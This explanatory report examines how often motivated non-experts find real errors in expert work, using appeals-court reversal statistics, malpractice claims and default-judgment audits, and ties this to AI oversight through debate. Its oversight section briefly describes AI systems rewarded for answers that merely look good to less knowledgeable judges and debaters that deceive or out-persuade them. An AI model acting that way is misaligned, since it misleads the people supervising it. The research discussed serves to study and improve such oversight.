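# Whether motivated non-experts find real errors in expert work

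## What is being asked, and how a critic is scored

People with no training in a field often claim to have found mistakes in experts' work. Litigants without lawyers tell appeals courts that a trial judge got the law wrong, hobbyists report bugs in professional software, and amateurs write to journals about errors in published papers. Many stand to gain if their complaint succeeds. How often they are right is an empirical question. The answer also matters for supervising advanced AI systems, because some proposals depend on a person with limited knowledge judging whether a criticism of an expert's work is sound.

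In this report, an objection is one specific claim that a piece of work contains an error, and a critique is a set of objections. A non-expert critic has no professional training in the field of the work they object to. The judge is whoever decides whether to accept an objection, such as a court, a software maintainer, an editor, a human rater or an AI model. A motivated critic gains if the judge accepts their objection, whether or not it is true.

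### A critic, a brief and a lost appeal

Suppose a retired bookkeeper who has never studied law follows a lawsuit between two neighbours over a shared driveway. The neighbour who lost at trial has appealed, and a law firm is defending the trial court's decision for the other. The bookkeeper reads the firm's written argument and notes five errors: a past case she thinks the firm misdescribed, a quotation with its second half missing, a date that does not match the trial transcript, a deadline she counts differently, and a conclusion that does not seem to follow. Some months later, the appeals court rules against the firm's client. She tells her friends that she caught a law firm in five mistakes.

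She may have, but the ruling does not establish it, given what an appeals court decides. In the US federal system, the losing side in a trial court can normally appeal, and a panel of three judges hears the case, according to the U.S. Courts' *Appeals* page. The panel does not usually consider new witnesses or new evidence. The American Bar Association explains that the argument is usually about errors in the trial's procedure or in the judge's interpretation of the law.

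Each side makes its case in a brief, which the U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines as a written statement of "one side's legal and factual arguments". The side that appeals, the appellant, files first. California Courts' *Step 4*, part of a self-help guide to appeals, says the opening brief should argue that the trial court made a legal mistake and explain how the mistake affected the decision. The other side, the appellee, answers that the decision was correct or that any error was too small to change the outcome. The court then affirms the ruling, leaving it in place, or reverses it, overturning all or part of it. A reversal often comes with a remand, an order sending the case back to the lower court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Legal Terms Glossary* says a remand does not always change the final result.

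A brief is advocacy, and the court judges the ruling under appeal. The firm in the driveway case could have written a flawless brief for a client who had won at trial because of somebody else's mistake. The court's decision to reverse also doesn't show which of the bookkeeper's five objections were correct or important. The court may have reversed on a ground she never listed. It may have agreed with her about the misdescribed case, reversed for that reason alone, and never reached her other four points. Or all five objections may be true but trivial.

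If critics are scored by whether the briefs they attack lose, they can score well without reading them. When an appeal has a clear winner, one of the two main briefs belongs to the loser, so half of the briefs will lose for a critic who attacks them all. A critic who attacks only appellants' briefs does better. In a court that reversed one ruling in ten (real rates differ by court and by kind of case), 90% of those briefs would lose.

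Professional filings do contain errors for a critic to find. David Lat, who writes about the legal profession, has reported one example. John Kucera, a partner at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, oversaw a brief that his team had prepared partly with AI tools. Opposing counsel tabulated citation errors in it, and Kucera then acknowledged in a declaration to the court that the brief contained "material citation errors". This evidence of error does not depend on who wins, because a citation can be checked against its source and the lawyer responsible for the brief has conceded the point. Such errors are not isolated. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, cited a count of 239 US cases in which lawyers' work contained AI hallucinations, meaning material that an AI system had made up.

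### Producing objections, being right, being believed

In her boast, the bookkeeper treats three claims as one: that she produced objections, that the objections are true, and that a judge could tell which are true. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

The bookkeeper clearly produced objections, since she has a list. Producing an objection takes more than a suspicion, and well-informed people can fail at it. *Writeup* describes experiments that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019, in which people argued over physics puzzles before a judge who knew less physics. In one exercise, Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure that an argument from Bernoulli's principle (pressure falls where a fluid flows faster) led to the wrong answer, but she could not point to the flaw. A critic in that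 position has the right verdict but no objection, while the bookkeeper may have a full list of objections and a verdict that was right for unrelated reasons.

Whether her objections are true depends on the brief, not on whether anyone agrees with them. Courts and editors sometimes accept false objections or reject true ones. Their decisions are still the easiest measure to get, which is why so much evidence about critics counts accepted objections even though the question is whether the objections were true.

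The remaining claim is about the judge more than the critic. If one of the five objections is true, the list is valuable to someone who can identify it, but anyone else is left with five confident statements, four of them wrong. An appeals court is trained to identify the true one. Many other judges are not, and they can conclude very little from a critic's hit rate alone.

### Training and motive

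A critic's training and motive are separate properties. The opposing counsel who went through the Boies Schiller brief had both legal training and a client who would benefit. A litigant who appears *pro se* (without a lawyer) has the motive but usually lacks the training. A law professor who reads the same brief for a seminar has training but nothing at stake. The bookkeeper has neither training nor a motive, if she really does not care who gets the driveway.

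The distinction matters because training and motive should affect a critique in different ways. Trained critics know which rule applies and which departures from it count, while motivated critics work harder and also object more readily. Barnes and colleagues noticed this readiness to object under their own rules, which could let a single contested objection decide a whole debate. They pointed out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of succeeding. A losing party will therefore rationally raise objections that it expects to fail most of the time. Motivated critics should find more of the errors that exist, but also raise more false alarms, which make the real errors harder to pick out. A study that compares *pro se* litigants with lawyers varies training and holds motive roughly constant, while a study of paid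 and unpaid bug hunters does something close to the opposite, so neither result can substitute for the other.

### Scalable oversight and debate

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives long research plans and sequences of actions in a codebase as examples of work that a supervisor may be unable to check thoroughly. Barnes and colleagues illustrate the incentive problem with a physicist whose employer pays for answers according to how good they look to a layperson. This rewards lazy and incorrect answers as long as they look good. Training an AI system on the approval of people who know less than it does creates the same incentive.

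One proposed remedy is to give the supervisor a critic. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each is motivated to criticize the other. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, lists debate alongside a simpler method called critique, in which a model identifies possible flaws in a proposed solution. Both methods depend on all three claims that the bookkeeper treated as one, including the claim about the judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised that issue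 early, asking whether humans can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### Precision, recall and the likelihood ratio

It takes a long record and the right calculations to show whether a critic is any good. Suppose a critic reads 1,000 trial-court rulings under appeal and, before the appeals court decides, either objects to each ruling or lets it pass. The court later reverses 100 and affirms 900. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

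| | Court reversed | Court affirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic objected | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Critic let it pass | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Assume for the moment that reversal marks a faulty ruling and affirmance a sound one, and count one objection per ruling.

Precision is the share of the critic's objections that are correct, here 60 out of 240, or 25%. Recall is the share of the existing errors that the critic finds, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the critic objects to faulty work than to sound work. This critic objected to 60% of the reversed rulings and 20% of the affirmed ones (180 out of 900), so the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the objections carry no information.

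The critic's precision of 25% has to be compared with the reversal base rate, which is the share of comparable appeals that end in reversal regardless of what any critic said. Here that rate is 10%. Someone who picked 240 of the 1,000 rulings at random would expect to find 24 reversals, while the critic's 240 objections identified 60. The critic was wrong in three objections out of four, but still found two and a half times as many reversals as expected by chance.

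Odds make the connection exact. Before the critic speaks, the odds that a given ruling will fall are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. An objection multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

(1 to 9) × 3 = 3 to 9 = 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

We also learn something when the critic lets a ruling pass. The court reversed 40 of the 760 rulings the critic let pass, about 5%, which is half the base rate.

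A critic's precision depends on how often courts reverse the rulings being judged. With the likelihood ratio held at 3, precision would be about 6% where courts reverse 2% of rulings and 75% where they reverse half. A precision of 25% is no better than picking rulings at random where courts reverse 25% of them, and it is worse than random where they reverse 40%. A report that some group of critics was "right a quarter of the time" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how often the work they judged was wrong.

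Each of the three measures can be misleading on its own. A critic who objects to everything has perfect recall, but precision equal to the base rate. A critic who objects to only one ruling in a thousand, because it contains an obvious blunder, has perfect precision but has found only 1% of the errors. The likelihood ratio is 1 for the first critic, which correctly shows that the objections are uninformative, but it is infinite for the second, despite all the errors that critic missed.

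The table also counts results by ruling, although the bookkeeper made individual objections. Suppose the critic had raised five objections against each of the 240 rulings, and that each of the 60 reversals rested on exactly one of them. The court would then have confirmed 60 of 1,200 objections, or 5%. The other 1,140 would not all be false, because a court that has found one sufficient reason to reverse need not rule on the rest, and a court can affirm a ruling despite an error too small to matter. But nobody would know how many were true. A critic might even earn the ratio of 3 without a single true objection, by having noticed that appeals courts often reverse one particular trial judge. The table can therefore establish skill at picking out vulnerable rulings, but not skill at finding errors.

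A judge can misuse even a skilled critic. A judge who cannot assess the 1,000 rulings and adopts the critic's view every time condemns 180 sound rulings and passes 40 faulty ones, for 220 mistakes. A judge who ignores the critic and presumes every ruling sound makes 100. The objections help only if the judge checks each one and can tell whether the error is there. *When does debate help a weak judge?* similarly recommends checking, before anyone relies on debate to train a model, whether the critic is better than the judge at telling good work from bad and whether the judge verifies critiques or takes them on trust.

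## What a reversal shows about error, and how often courts reverse

Appeals courts decide a narrower question than whether the trial judge made a mistake. Their rules leave many real mistakes standing, and they also overturn some rulings in which the judge made no mistake. The arithmetic above miscounts both kinds of ruling, because it treats reversed rulings as faulty and affirmed ones as sound.

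### How a real error survives

If the trial judge in the driveway case did get something wrong, a higher court will review the mistake only if somebody appeals on time. Normally only a party who lost something has reason to appeal, so a mistake that hurt the winner usually goes unreviewed. The appellant also chooses which points to raise, and courts generally treat an argument missing from the opening brief as abandoned. If the bookkeeper spots an error that the appellant's lawyer overlooked, the court will probably never consider it.

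Most arguments must also have been raised at trial. A lawyer who stayed silent while the judge admitted a doubtful survey map has usually forfeited the point, because the judge had no chance to correct the mistake. Criminal cases have a narrow exception called plain-error review. In *United States v. Olano* (1993), the Supreme Court required an obvious error that affected the defendant's substantial rights, usually by changing the outcome, and that seriously damaged the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings. But a federal appeals court must check that the courts had jurisdiction, the power to hear the case, even if neither side asks, so it can overturn a ruling for a reason that no lawyer or outside critic had raised.

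The appeals court reviews an argument that gets this far under a standard of review, which sets how much it defers to the trial court on that kind of question. On questions of law, such as what an unambiguous deed means, it decides afresh (*de novo*). It overturns a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. If the judge believed the wrong witness about who paved the driveway, the finding will probably stand, because the Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985) that an appeals court may not overturn a plausible finding merely because it would have weighed the evidence differently. The court overturns judgement calls, such as whether to accept a late expert report, only for abuse of discretion, meaning that the judge went outside the range of reasonable choices. An appeals court can therefore affirm even when a critic is right that the trial judge got a fact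 wrong and the appeals judges privately agree.

If the court finds an error, it asks whether the error mattered. Suppose the judge wrongly admitted a photograph of the driveway, but the deed and four witnesses proved the same point. The court will call the error harmless and affirm. The test is stricter for constitutional violations in criminal cases. Since *Chapman v. California* (1967), the prosecution has had to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. For a few errors, known as structural errors, the court reverses without asking about their effect. For example, it will reverse a conviction if the defendant was wrongly denied the paid lawyer of their choice, even if the verdict was correct.

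An appeals court can also affirm for a reason the trial judge never gave, as long as the record supports it. (Federal courts generally can't do this for government agencies. Since *SEC v. Chenery* in 1943, they have generally had to judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency itself gave.) For example, a trial judge may have misread a deed but still have been right to rule against the appellant because the claim came too late. A critic who pointed out the misreading would be correct, but anyone scoring her by whether the court reversed would mark her wrong. Reading the appeals court's opinion partly solves this problem, since judges often acknowledge an error before calling it harmless, but it doesn't help with points the court never addressed.

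### How a ruling falls without a mistake

The law can change between the trial and the appeal. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, prosecutors relied on a federal obstruction statute, which they read as covering every kind of obstructive conduct directed at an official proceeding. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, adopted that reading. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Fischer v. United States* (2024) and limited the offence to impairing records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, June 2026). In July 2026, the same court described four other defendants' obstruction convictions as unlikely to survive an appeal after *Fischer*. A trial judge who had followed the D.C. Circuit's reading was obeying binding precedent, so a critic who checked the judge's work against the law at the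 time would have found nothing wrong.

Courts vacate (cancel) other rulings because the dispute has ended. In *United States of America v. Glenn Allen Brooks* (2025), the D.C. Circuit vacated the trial court's judgment in a one-page order and sent the case back for dismissal as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. The order identifies no error. It cites an earlier case in which the president pardoned the defendant before the courts had finished with the conviction.

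This limits what a critic can prove by pointing to reversals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of 100 appealed rulings contain a real mistake, and that the court reverses ten, nine because of those mistakes and one because the law changed. A perfect critic would object to exactly the 30 faulty rulings, and the court would reverse nine of them. If we counted only reversed rulings as errors, her precision would be 30%. Her likelihood ratio would be just under 4, because she objected to 90% of the reversed rulings and 23% of the affirmed ones. She would look only slightly better than the critic in the earlier table, whose ratio was 3, even though she never made a false objection.

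### Why a brief is harder to score than a ruling

An appeals court decides whether a ruling stands, but never whether a brief is sound, even though most of the argument is in the briefs. U.S. Courts reports that in the year to 30 September 2025, the federal appeals courts decided 76.2% of their merits cases on the briefs, without oral argument. If a side is going to win anyway, the judges can ignore a bad page in its brief.

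A lawyer can also lose with a flawless brief, as the firm might have in the driveway case. An appellant's lawyer may have nothing better to challenge than a finding of fact that the clear-error standard protects. Court-appointed defence lawyers sometimes file an *Anders* brief, named after a 1967 Supreme Court case, to tell the court that they have found no arguable ground for appeal. If the court agrees that the lawyer is right, the client loses the appeal.

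When briefs are scored by who wins, a critic can also score well just by knowing who appealed. In a court that reverses 10% of rulings, a critic who condemns every appellant's brief is counted as right 90% of the time, and one who condemns every appellee's brief 10% of the time. If the court reversed 90% of rulings, the two critics' scores would swap.

A critic who condemns every appellant's brief still gets a high likelihood ratio if the scorer pools both sides' briefs. In 100 appeals in the first court, with one brief from each side, 90 appellants' briefs and ten appellees' briefs lose. The critic therefore condemns 90 of the 100 losing briefs and only ten of the 100 winning ones, which gives a ratio of 9, more than twice that of the perfect critic of rulings. If the scorer counts only appellants' briefs, the critic has condemned every loser and every winner, and the ratio drops to 1.

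So if wins and losses are the only data, briefs should be compared only with others from the same side. Checking a brief against its sources, regardless of the outcome, is a better test, and opposing counsel did this with the Boies Schiller brief.

### How often courts reverse

Ten per cent is a reasonable round number for the reversal rate in ordinary federal appeals. The overall rate was 7.9% in the year to 30 September 2025, according to U.S. Courts, but it varied widely by type of case. The figures below exclude proceedings that begin in an appeals court and cases in the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court.

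| Type of case | Decided on the merits | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private civil cases | 5,602 | 647 | 11.5% |
| Civil cases involving the US government | 1,363 | 155 | 11.4% |
| Criminal | 6,962 | 521 | 7.5% |
| Appeals from administrative agencies | 2,454 | 152 | 6.2% |
| Prisoner petitions, US government not a party | 3,237 | 151 | 4.7% |
| Bankruptcy | 648 | 28 | 4.3% |
| Prisoner petitions, US government a party | 1,444 | 57 | 3.9% |
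| All of these | 21,710 | 1,711 | 7.9% |

The national criminal reversal rate falls from 7.5% to about 5.4% without the D.C. Circuit, which reversed in 153 of 176 criminal appeals, or 86.9%. No other circuit exceeded 17%. The likely explanation is the pardons that President Trump issued on his first day back in office in January 2025, more than 1,500 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), followed by orders like the one in *Brooks*. This is an inference, because U.S. Courts gives no reasons for the reversals it counts. If every reversal counted as proof of error, a critic who had objected to every January 6 conviction in that court would have scored very well that year, mostly because of an election.

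Reversal rates also depend on how cases are counted. U.S. Courts classes a ruling affirmed in part and reversed in part as affirmed, so a critic who found an error that overturned half the judgment would count as wrong. It also includes dismissals in the total. Among prisoner petitions in which the US government was not a party, 1,517 of the 3,237 decisions concerned only a certificate of appealability, which many prisoners need before their appeal can go ahead. Among the remaining 1,720, the reversal rate is 8.8%, nearly double the published 4.7%.

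Sisk and Heise (2015), in *"Too Many Notes"?*, made different choices and found a much higher reversal rate, 34.4%. They sampled civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, decided between 2010 and 2013. They included only cases with lawyers on both sides and a decision on the merits, treated any partial reversal as a reversal, and counted individual judges' votes. In the U.S. Courts figures for 2025, the same circuit reversed 12.9% of private civil rulings. The years differ, so counting rules may not explain the whole gap, but a critic's success rate is comparable only to a base rate counted the same way.

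The US Supreme Court reverses far more often because it chooses its cases, and the justices tend to choose rulings they suspect are wrong. It also hears very few cases, with 68 argued in each of the 2023 and 2024 Terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). (A Term begins in October and is named for that year.) In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) found that always predicting reversal would have been right in 73% of the 2024 Term's cases. In such a court, a critic who condemned every appellee's brief would look skilled.

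A high reversal rate in the Supreme Court is almost no evidence of how often a lower court is wrong, because the justices choose which rulings to review. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* reports that the Supreme Court has overturned 196 Ninth Circuit rulings since 2007, or 79% of those it reviewed. The Ninth Circuit decides about 5,200 matters on the merits in a single year, so the 79% describes only a tiny fraction of its rulings. The same caution applies to the Fifth Circuit, which the justices reversed in eight of 11 cases in the latest Term and seven of ten the year before, according to The Texas Lawbook (2026).

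The effect of choosing cases is even plainer in state courts. *State Criminal Appeals Revealed* (Heise, King and Heise, 2017) used a national sample of felony appeals decided in 2010, excluding death-penalty cases and appeals by the prosecution. Defendants won a favourable decision in 14.9% of 2,080 first appeals of right, which the court had to hear. In top courts that could refuse a case, defendants won in 2.8% of the 1,425 appeals they brought, but in 44.9% of those the courts agreed to hear. A critic should therefore expect about a 3% chance of success before the court has picked its cases, rising to about 45% if the court agrees to hear theirs.

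The share of first appeals favouring the defendant also varied by state, from 3.8% in Texas to 25.6% in Ohio among states with at least 100 first appeals in the sample. These data are more than 15 years old, and Heise and colleagues suggest that defendants' success had already declined over the preceding decades, so the rates may have changed since.

### What a forecaster could predict without looking for errors

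A critic should have to do better than the average reversal rate for the relevant court. Someone who objected to every private civil ruling appealed to the Fifth Circuit would have been right 15.2% of the time in the 2025 figures, almost twice the national rate for all appeals, just by choosing the court and the type of case. Other facts available before the decision also help predict the outcome.

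One of them is which side appealed. The law professors Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg studied appeals after federal civil trials between 1988 and 1997 in *Appeal from Jury or Judge Trial* (2000). In personal-injury cases tried by a jury, defendants who appealed won reversals 31.17% of the time (369 appeals), and plaintiffs 12.35% of the time (680 appeals). Suppose a critic who knew only which side had appealed objected to every ruling that a defendant appealed and to none that a plaintiff appealed. Defendants won about 115 reversals and plaintiffs about 84, so the critic would have caught 58% of the reversals while objecting to 30% of the affirmed rulings, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

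Clermont and Eisenberg suspected that appeals judges correct for what they see as juries' bias towards injured plaintiffs. Consistent with this, they found almost no gap between the two sides' success on appeal in judge-tried cases outside personal injury, where defendants won 21.65% of their appeals and plaintiffs 22.37%. Another possible explanation is the standard of review. A plaintiff who loses before a jury often has to argue that the jury weighed the facts wrongly, which appeals courts rarely accept, while a defendant can more often raise a point of law that the court decides afresh. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but under either one, defendants' greater success on appeal need not mean that trial courts make more mistakes against them.

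The length of a brief is a similar clue. Sisk and Heise found that appellants who filed longer briefs were more likely to win a reversal, and that exceptionally short appellants' briefs were much more likely to come from the losing side. A lay critic might reasonably have expected the reverse, since judges often complain that long briefs signal weak cases. Sisk and Heise suggest that the rulings most open to reversal arise in complicated cases, which take more words to explain. If so, padding a brief would not help. But a critic could still, without finding a single error, be right more often by condemning only the shortest appellants' briefs than by condemning appellants' briefs at random. Sisk and Heise also found that appellees did better when their lead lawyer had more experience of federal appeals, although that result weakened to marginal significance when they left out cases in which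 both sides appealed.

Researchers have taken this sort of prediction furthest with the Supreme Court. Stiglitz recounts a contest over the Term that began in 2002, in which Theodore Ruger and colleagues set a simple algorithm against 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. The algorithm used six features of each case:

- the court it came from
- the area of law
- the type of party asking for review
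- the type of party opposing it
- the ideological direction of the ruling below
- whether the party asking for review had made a constitutional claim

A statistical model using six coarse facts about each case predicted 75% of outcomes correctly. The experts, who had legal training and knew the cases, forecast only cases in their own fields. They got 59% right, or 66% when the researchers used the majority view of the experts on each case.

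Stiglitz then compared several forecasters on the 2024 Term. The six-feature approach was right in 72% of cases, one point below the rule of always predicting reversal. A crowd of human forecasters, who had the advantage of reading commentary and waiting until just before the decision, reached 76%. His own system, a language model trained on 14 earlier Terms of rulings, briefs and oral arguments, reached 82%. The test covered fewer than 60 cases, so the crowd got about two more right than the "always reverse" rule did, and the model about five more. Stiglitz urges caution about so small a sample. The rule's accuracy also varies between Terms. Legalytics, a newsletter on court statistics, puts the historical success rate of the party asking for review at 66% or more. A critic of Supreme Court cases therefore has to beat whichever simple forecaster did best in the Terms being scored.

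A forecaster may read the briefs without assessing their arguments. Stiglitz trained his model to predict votes, and it learned patterns such as which justices tend to side with which kinds of party. It was right in about 90% of the cases decided in June, when the most contested rulings tend to come out, because those cases often split along familiar lines. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about four general-purpose language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested on every argued case of the 2025 Term. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds. A person who predicts reversals well may also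 be relying on such patterns, and may believe that they are spotting errors.

To apply this to a critic, the scorer asks a forecaster for the probability that each ruling will be reversed, using only facts known before the decision, and adds up the probabilities for the rulings the critic attacked. Suppose the critic attacks 20 rulings and the court reverses six. At a flat base rate of 10%, two reversals would be expected by chance, so the critic looks three times better than chance. But if most of the 20 were defendants' appeals from jury verdicts in a circuit that reverses often, the forecaster's probabilities might add up to five, which would put the critic one reversal above the forecast.

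This baseline can be too strict. If judges reverse complicated rulings partly because those rulings contain more mistakes, a forecast based on the length of the briefs already reflects some real errors, and a critic who found those errors by reading would get no credit for them. A model that has read the whole file makes this problem worse, since its forecasts may reflect signs of a weak argument as well as the justices' habits. The fairest baseline therefore uses facts that take no legal reading to collect, such as the court, the type of case and who appealed. Even when a critic beats that baseline, someone still has to compare the critic's objections, one by one, with the grounds in the court's opinion.

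## How selection and small samples can imitate skill

A critic with no skill can beat even a fair baseline if the cases counted weren't chosen at random. A successful objection is counted only if someone challenges the work, the two sides fail to settle, a court takes the appeal and explains its decision, and the critic mentions the result. Cases drop out at every stage, and they usually differ from the ones that stay. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

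### Which work people attack

Suppose trial judges make 1,000 rulings and get 200 of them wrong. The losing parties have some idea when a ruling is wrong, so they appeal 60% of the wrong rulings and 10% of the sound ones. Suppose also that the appeals court reverses every wrong ruling it hears and upholds every sound one.

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
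| Not appealed | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The court reverses 120 of the 200 rulings it reviews, so 60% of appeals succeed although only 20% of rulings are wrong. Someone who looked only at the appeals would think trial judges err three times as often as they do.

A critic who condemns every appealed ruling is right 60% of the time, but the losing parties chose which rulings to appeal. They were six times as likely to appeal a wrong ruling as a sound one, a likelihood ratio of 6. The critic's own likelihood ratio among the appealed rulings is 1, because the critic condemns wrong and sound ones alike. The critic also misses 80 wrong rulings, 40% of all the errors, because nobody appealed them.

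Researchers have measured this first filter in medicine, where hospitals keep records on patients whether or not they complain. In *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000), Studdert, Thomas and colleagues took a random sample of hospital stays from 1992. Nurses and then physicians reviewed 14,700 records and found 161 injuries caused by negligent care. The team searched malpractice insurers' files for claims by the same patients and found 18. The reviewers saw no negligence in 14 of those 18 cases, and no injury from treatment in ten of the 14.

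If each claim counts as an objection to the care, the patients' precision was 22% (four of 18 claims followed a negligent injury) and their recall was 2.5% (four of 161 negligent injuries led to a claim). Negligent injuries were rare, though, occurring in only about 1% of the stays. Patients claimed after 2.5% of the stays with a negligent injury and about 0.1% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 26.

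Most of that ratio arises because people who leave hospital unharmed have little to claim for. Among the 587 injuries from treatment, patients claimed after four of the 161 negligent ones and four of the 426 others. That ratio is only about 2.6, and with so few claims a rough 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 10, which includes 1. The patients could tell that something had gone wrong, but we can't tell from these data whether they could distinguish negligence from bad luck.

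Patients' circumstances also affected which care led to a claim. In Colorado, Studdert and colleagues found that negligently injured patients who never claimed were more likely than those who did to be 75 or older, to be on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and to have only a minor disability. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) found similarly low recall in New York, where eight of the 280 patients with negligent injuries in the sample filed claims.

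Precision looks much higher in a study of insurers' files. In *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* (2006), physicians reviewed a random sample of 1,452 closed claims and found no medical error in 37% of them, which leaves about 63% with an error. The gap between 22% and 63% may partly reflect the tiny number of claims in the hospital sample, and the two studies used different definitions and sources. But a sample of claims can't be used to measure recall, because it contains none of the errors for which patients filed no claim.

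### Errors that no opponent raised

Courts also issue many rulings that nobody contests, such as default judgments, which a court can enter for the plaintiff when the defendant ignores the lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited default judgments in debt-collection cases at one California court. The plaintiffs were debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Fewer than 9% of defendants in California debt-collection cases respond, so court staff usually have to check the plaintiff's papers, and they may have as little as four minutes per case.

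The team drew 100 random cases in which the court had granted default judgment. Law students checked the files against the requirements of California law, using guidelines that a practising lawyer and a law professor had developed with court experts. Three students checked each case independently, and the team used the majority view.

| What the auditors found | Cases out of 100 | What the court should have done |
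|---|---|---|
| Errors that the plaintiff could correct | 37 | Required amended papers first |
| Inconsistent amounts | 4 | Reduced the judgment |
| Major defects, such as a claim filed too late or missing key documents | 4 | Refused default judgment |

Between 37 and 45 of the 100 judgments had a defect, depending on how far the groups overlap, and no opponent had raised any of these defects. A researcher who counted successful challenges would therefore have concluded that this court made almost no errors. This is the opposite of the mistake in the invented example, where the appeals made judges look worse than they were.

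The auditors found major defects in six of a second random sample of 100 requests for default judgment. The court had rejected none of the 100 for failing the requirements the auditors checked.

A defect in the papers doesn't show that the defendant owed nothing, and most of the 37 correctable errors may have made no difference to who should have won. The labels were also imperfect. Pairs of student auditors agreed on 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement, but agreement corrected for chance was only moderate on two requirements, one of which covered the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. The sample is also small. With four major defects in 100 cases, the exact 95% interval for this court's true rate of major defects runs from about 1% to 10%.

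Random sampling still made it possible to score reviewers properly, because the cases that nobody had challenged had also been checked. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. The students who worked without AI help rejected 79% of the cases with a major defect and 19% of those without one, a likelihood ratio of about 4. If major defects occur in 4% of cases, as in the first sample, only about 15% of such rejections would be correct. A second group also saw an AI system's recommendations, supported by quotations they could check against the files. They rejected 86% of the cases with a major defect and 9% of the others, so about 28% of their rejections would be correct at the same defect rate.

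### Which disputes settle

When a defendant does fight, the two sides may settle before a judge rules. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) argued that the disputes that courts decide are not a representative sample of all disputes. It supported this with a model that *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) sets out in detail.

The model places each dispute at a point on a line. In a negligence case, for example, the point shows how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is another point on the same line, and the plaintiff wins every dispute at or beyond it. Both sides know the standard but can only estimate where their dispute lies. Their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread. Each side then works out the probability that the plaintiff will win.

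Call the plaintiff's figure *p* and the defendant's figure *d*. Let *J* be the amount at stake, *C* the two sides' combined cost of a trial and *S* their combined cost of settling. The plaintiff will refuse any offer worth less than the expected result of a trial, and the defendant will refuse to pay more than the expected loss. No amount satisfies both of them, and they go to trial, if

*p* − *d* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

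In words, the plaintiff has to be more optimistic than the defendant by enough to outweigh the savings from settling.

Suppose the claim is for $100,000 and a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 more than a settlement. They go to trial if their probabilities differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the plaintiff thinks the dispute lies exactly on the legal standard, *p* is 50%. If the defendant's estimate is lower by one standard deviation, the typical size of the errors, *d* is 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial.

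Now suppose the claim is much weaker, but the two sides disagree about the facts by just as much. The plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations short of the standard and the defendant's is three. The plaintiff sees about a 2% chance of winning and the defendant sees about 0.1%, so they settle because their predictions are so close. Strong claims settle for the same reason, so the cases that go to trial are mostly close ones.

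As both sides get better at estimating, the disputes that reach trial fall closer to the standard, with about equally many on each side. In the limit, plaintiffs would win exactly half, whether the law favoured plaintiffs or defendants and whether most of the original claims were strong or weak. Somebody who backed every plaintiff at trial would then be right half the time, even if nine in ten of the original claims were baseless.

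This result depends on several assumptions. One is that both sides have the same amount at stake. A surgeon who fears for her reputation has more to lose than the patient has to gain, so she will settle more of the claims she expects to lose, and plaintiffs should then win fewer than half of the trials. The model also assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk, settle whenever some amount would suit them both, and learn nothing from each other's offers.

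Priest and Klein supported their claims with simulations and graphs. More than 30 years later, *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) proved that the 50% limit follows from the model for a wide range of starting mixes of disputes. It also showed that when the parties' estimates are less accurate, Priest and Klein's looser claim that settlement always brings the win rate closer to 50% holds only sometimes.

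Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, replied that a different, widely used model of litigation has no tendency towards 50%. In this model, one side knows how strong the case is and the other doesn't. Suppose half of defendants have a 70% chance of losing at trial and the other half have a 20% chance. Each defendant knows which group they are in, but the plaintiff doesn't. The claim is for $100,000, and a trial costs each side $10,000.

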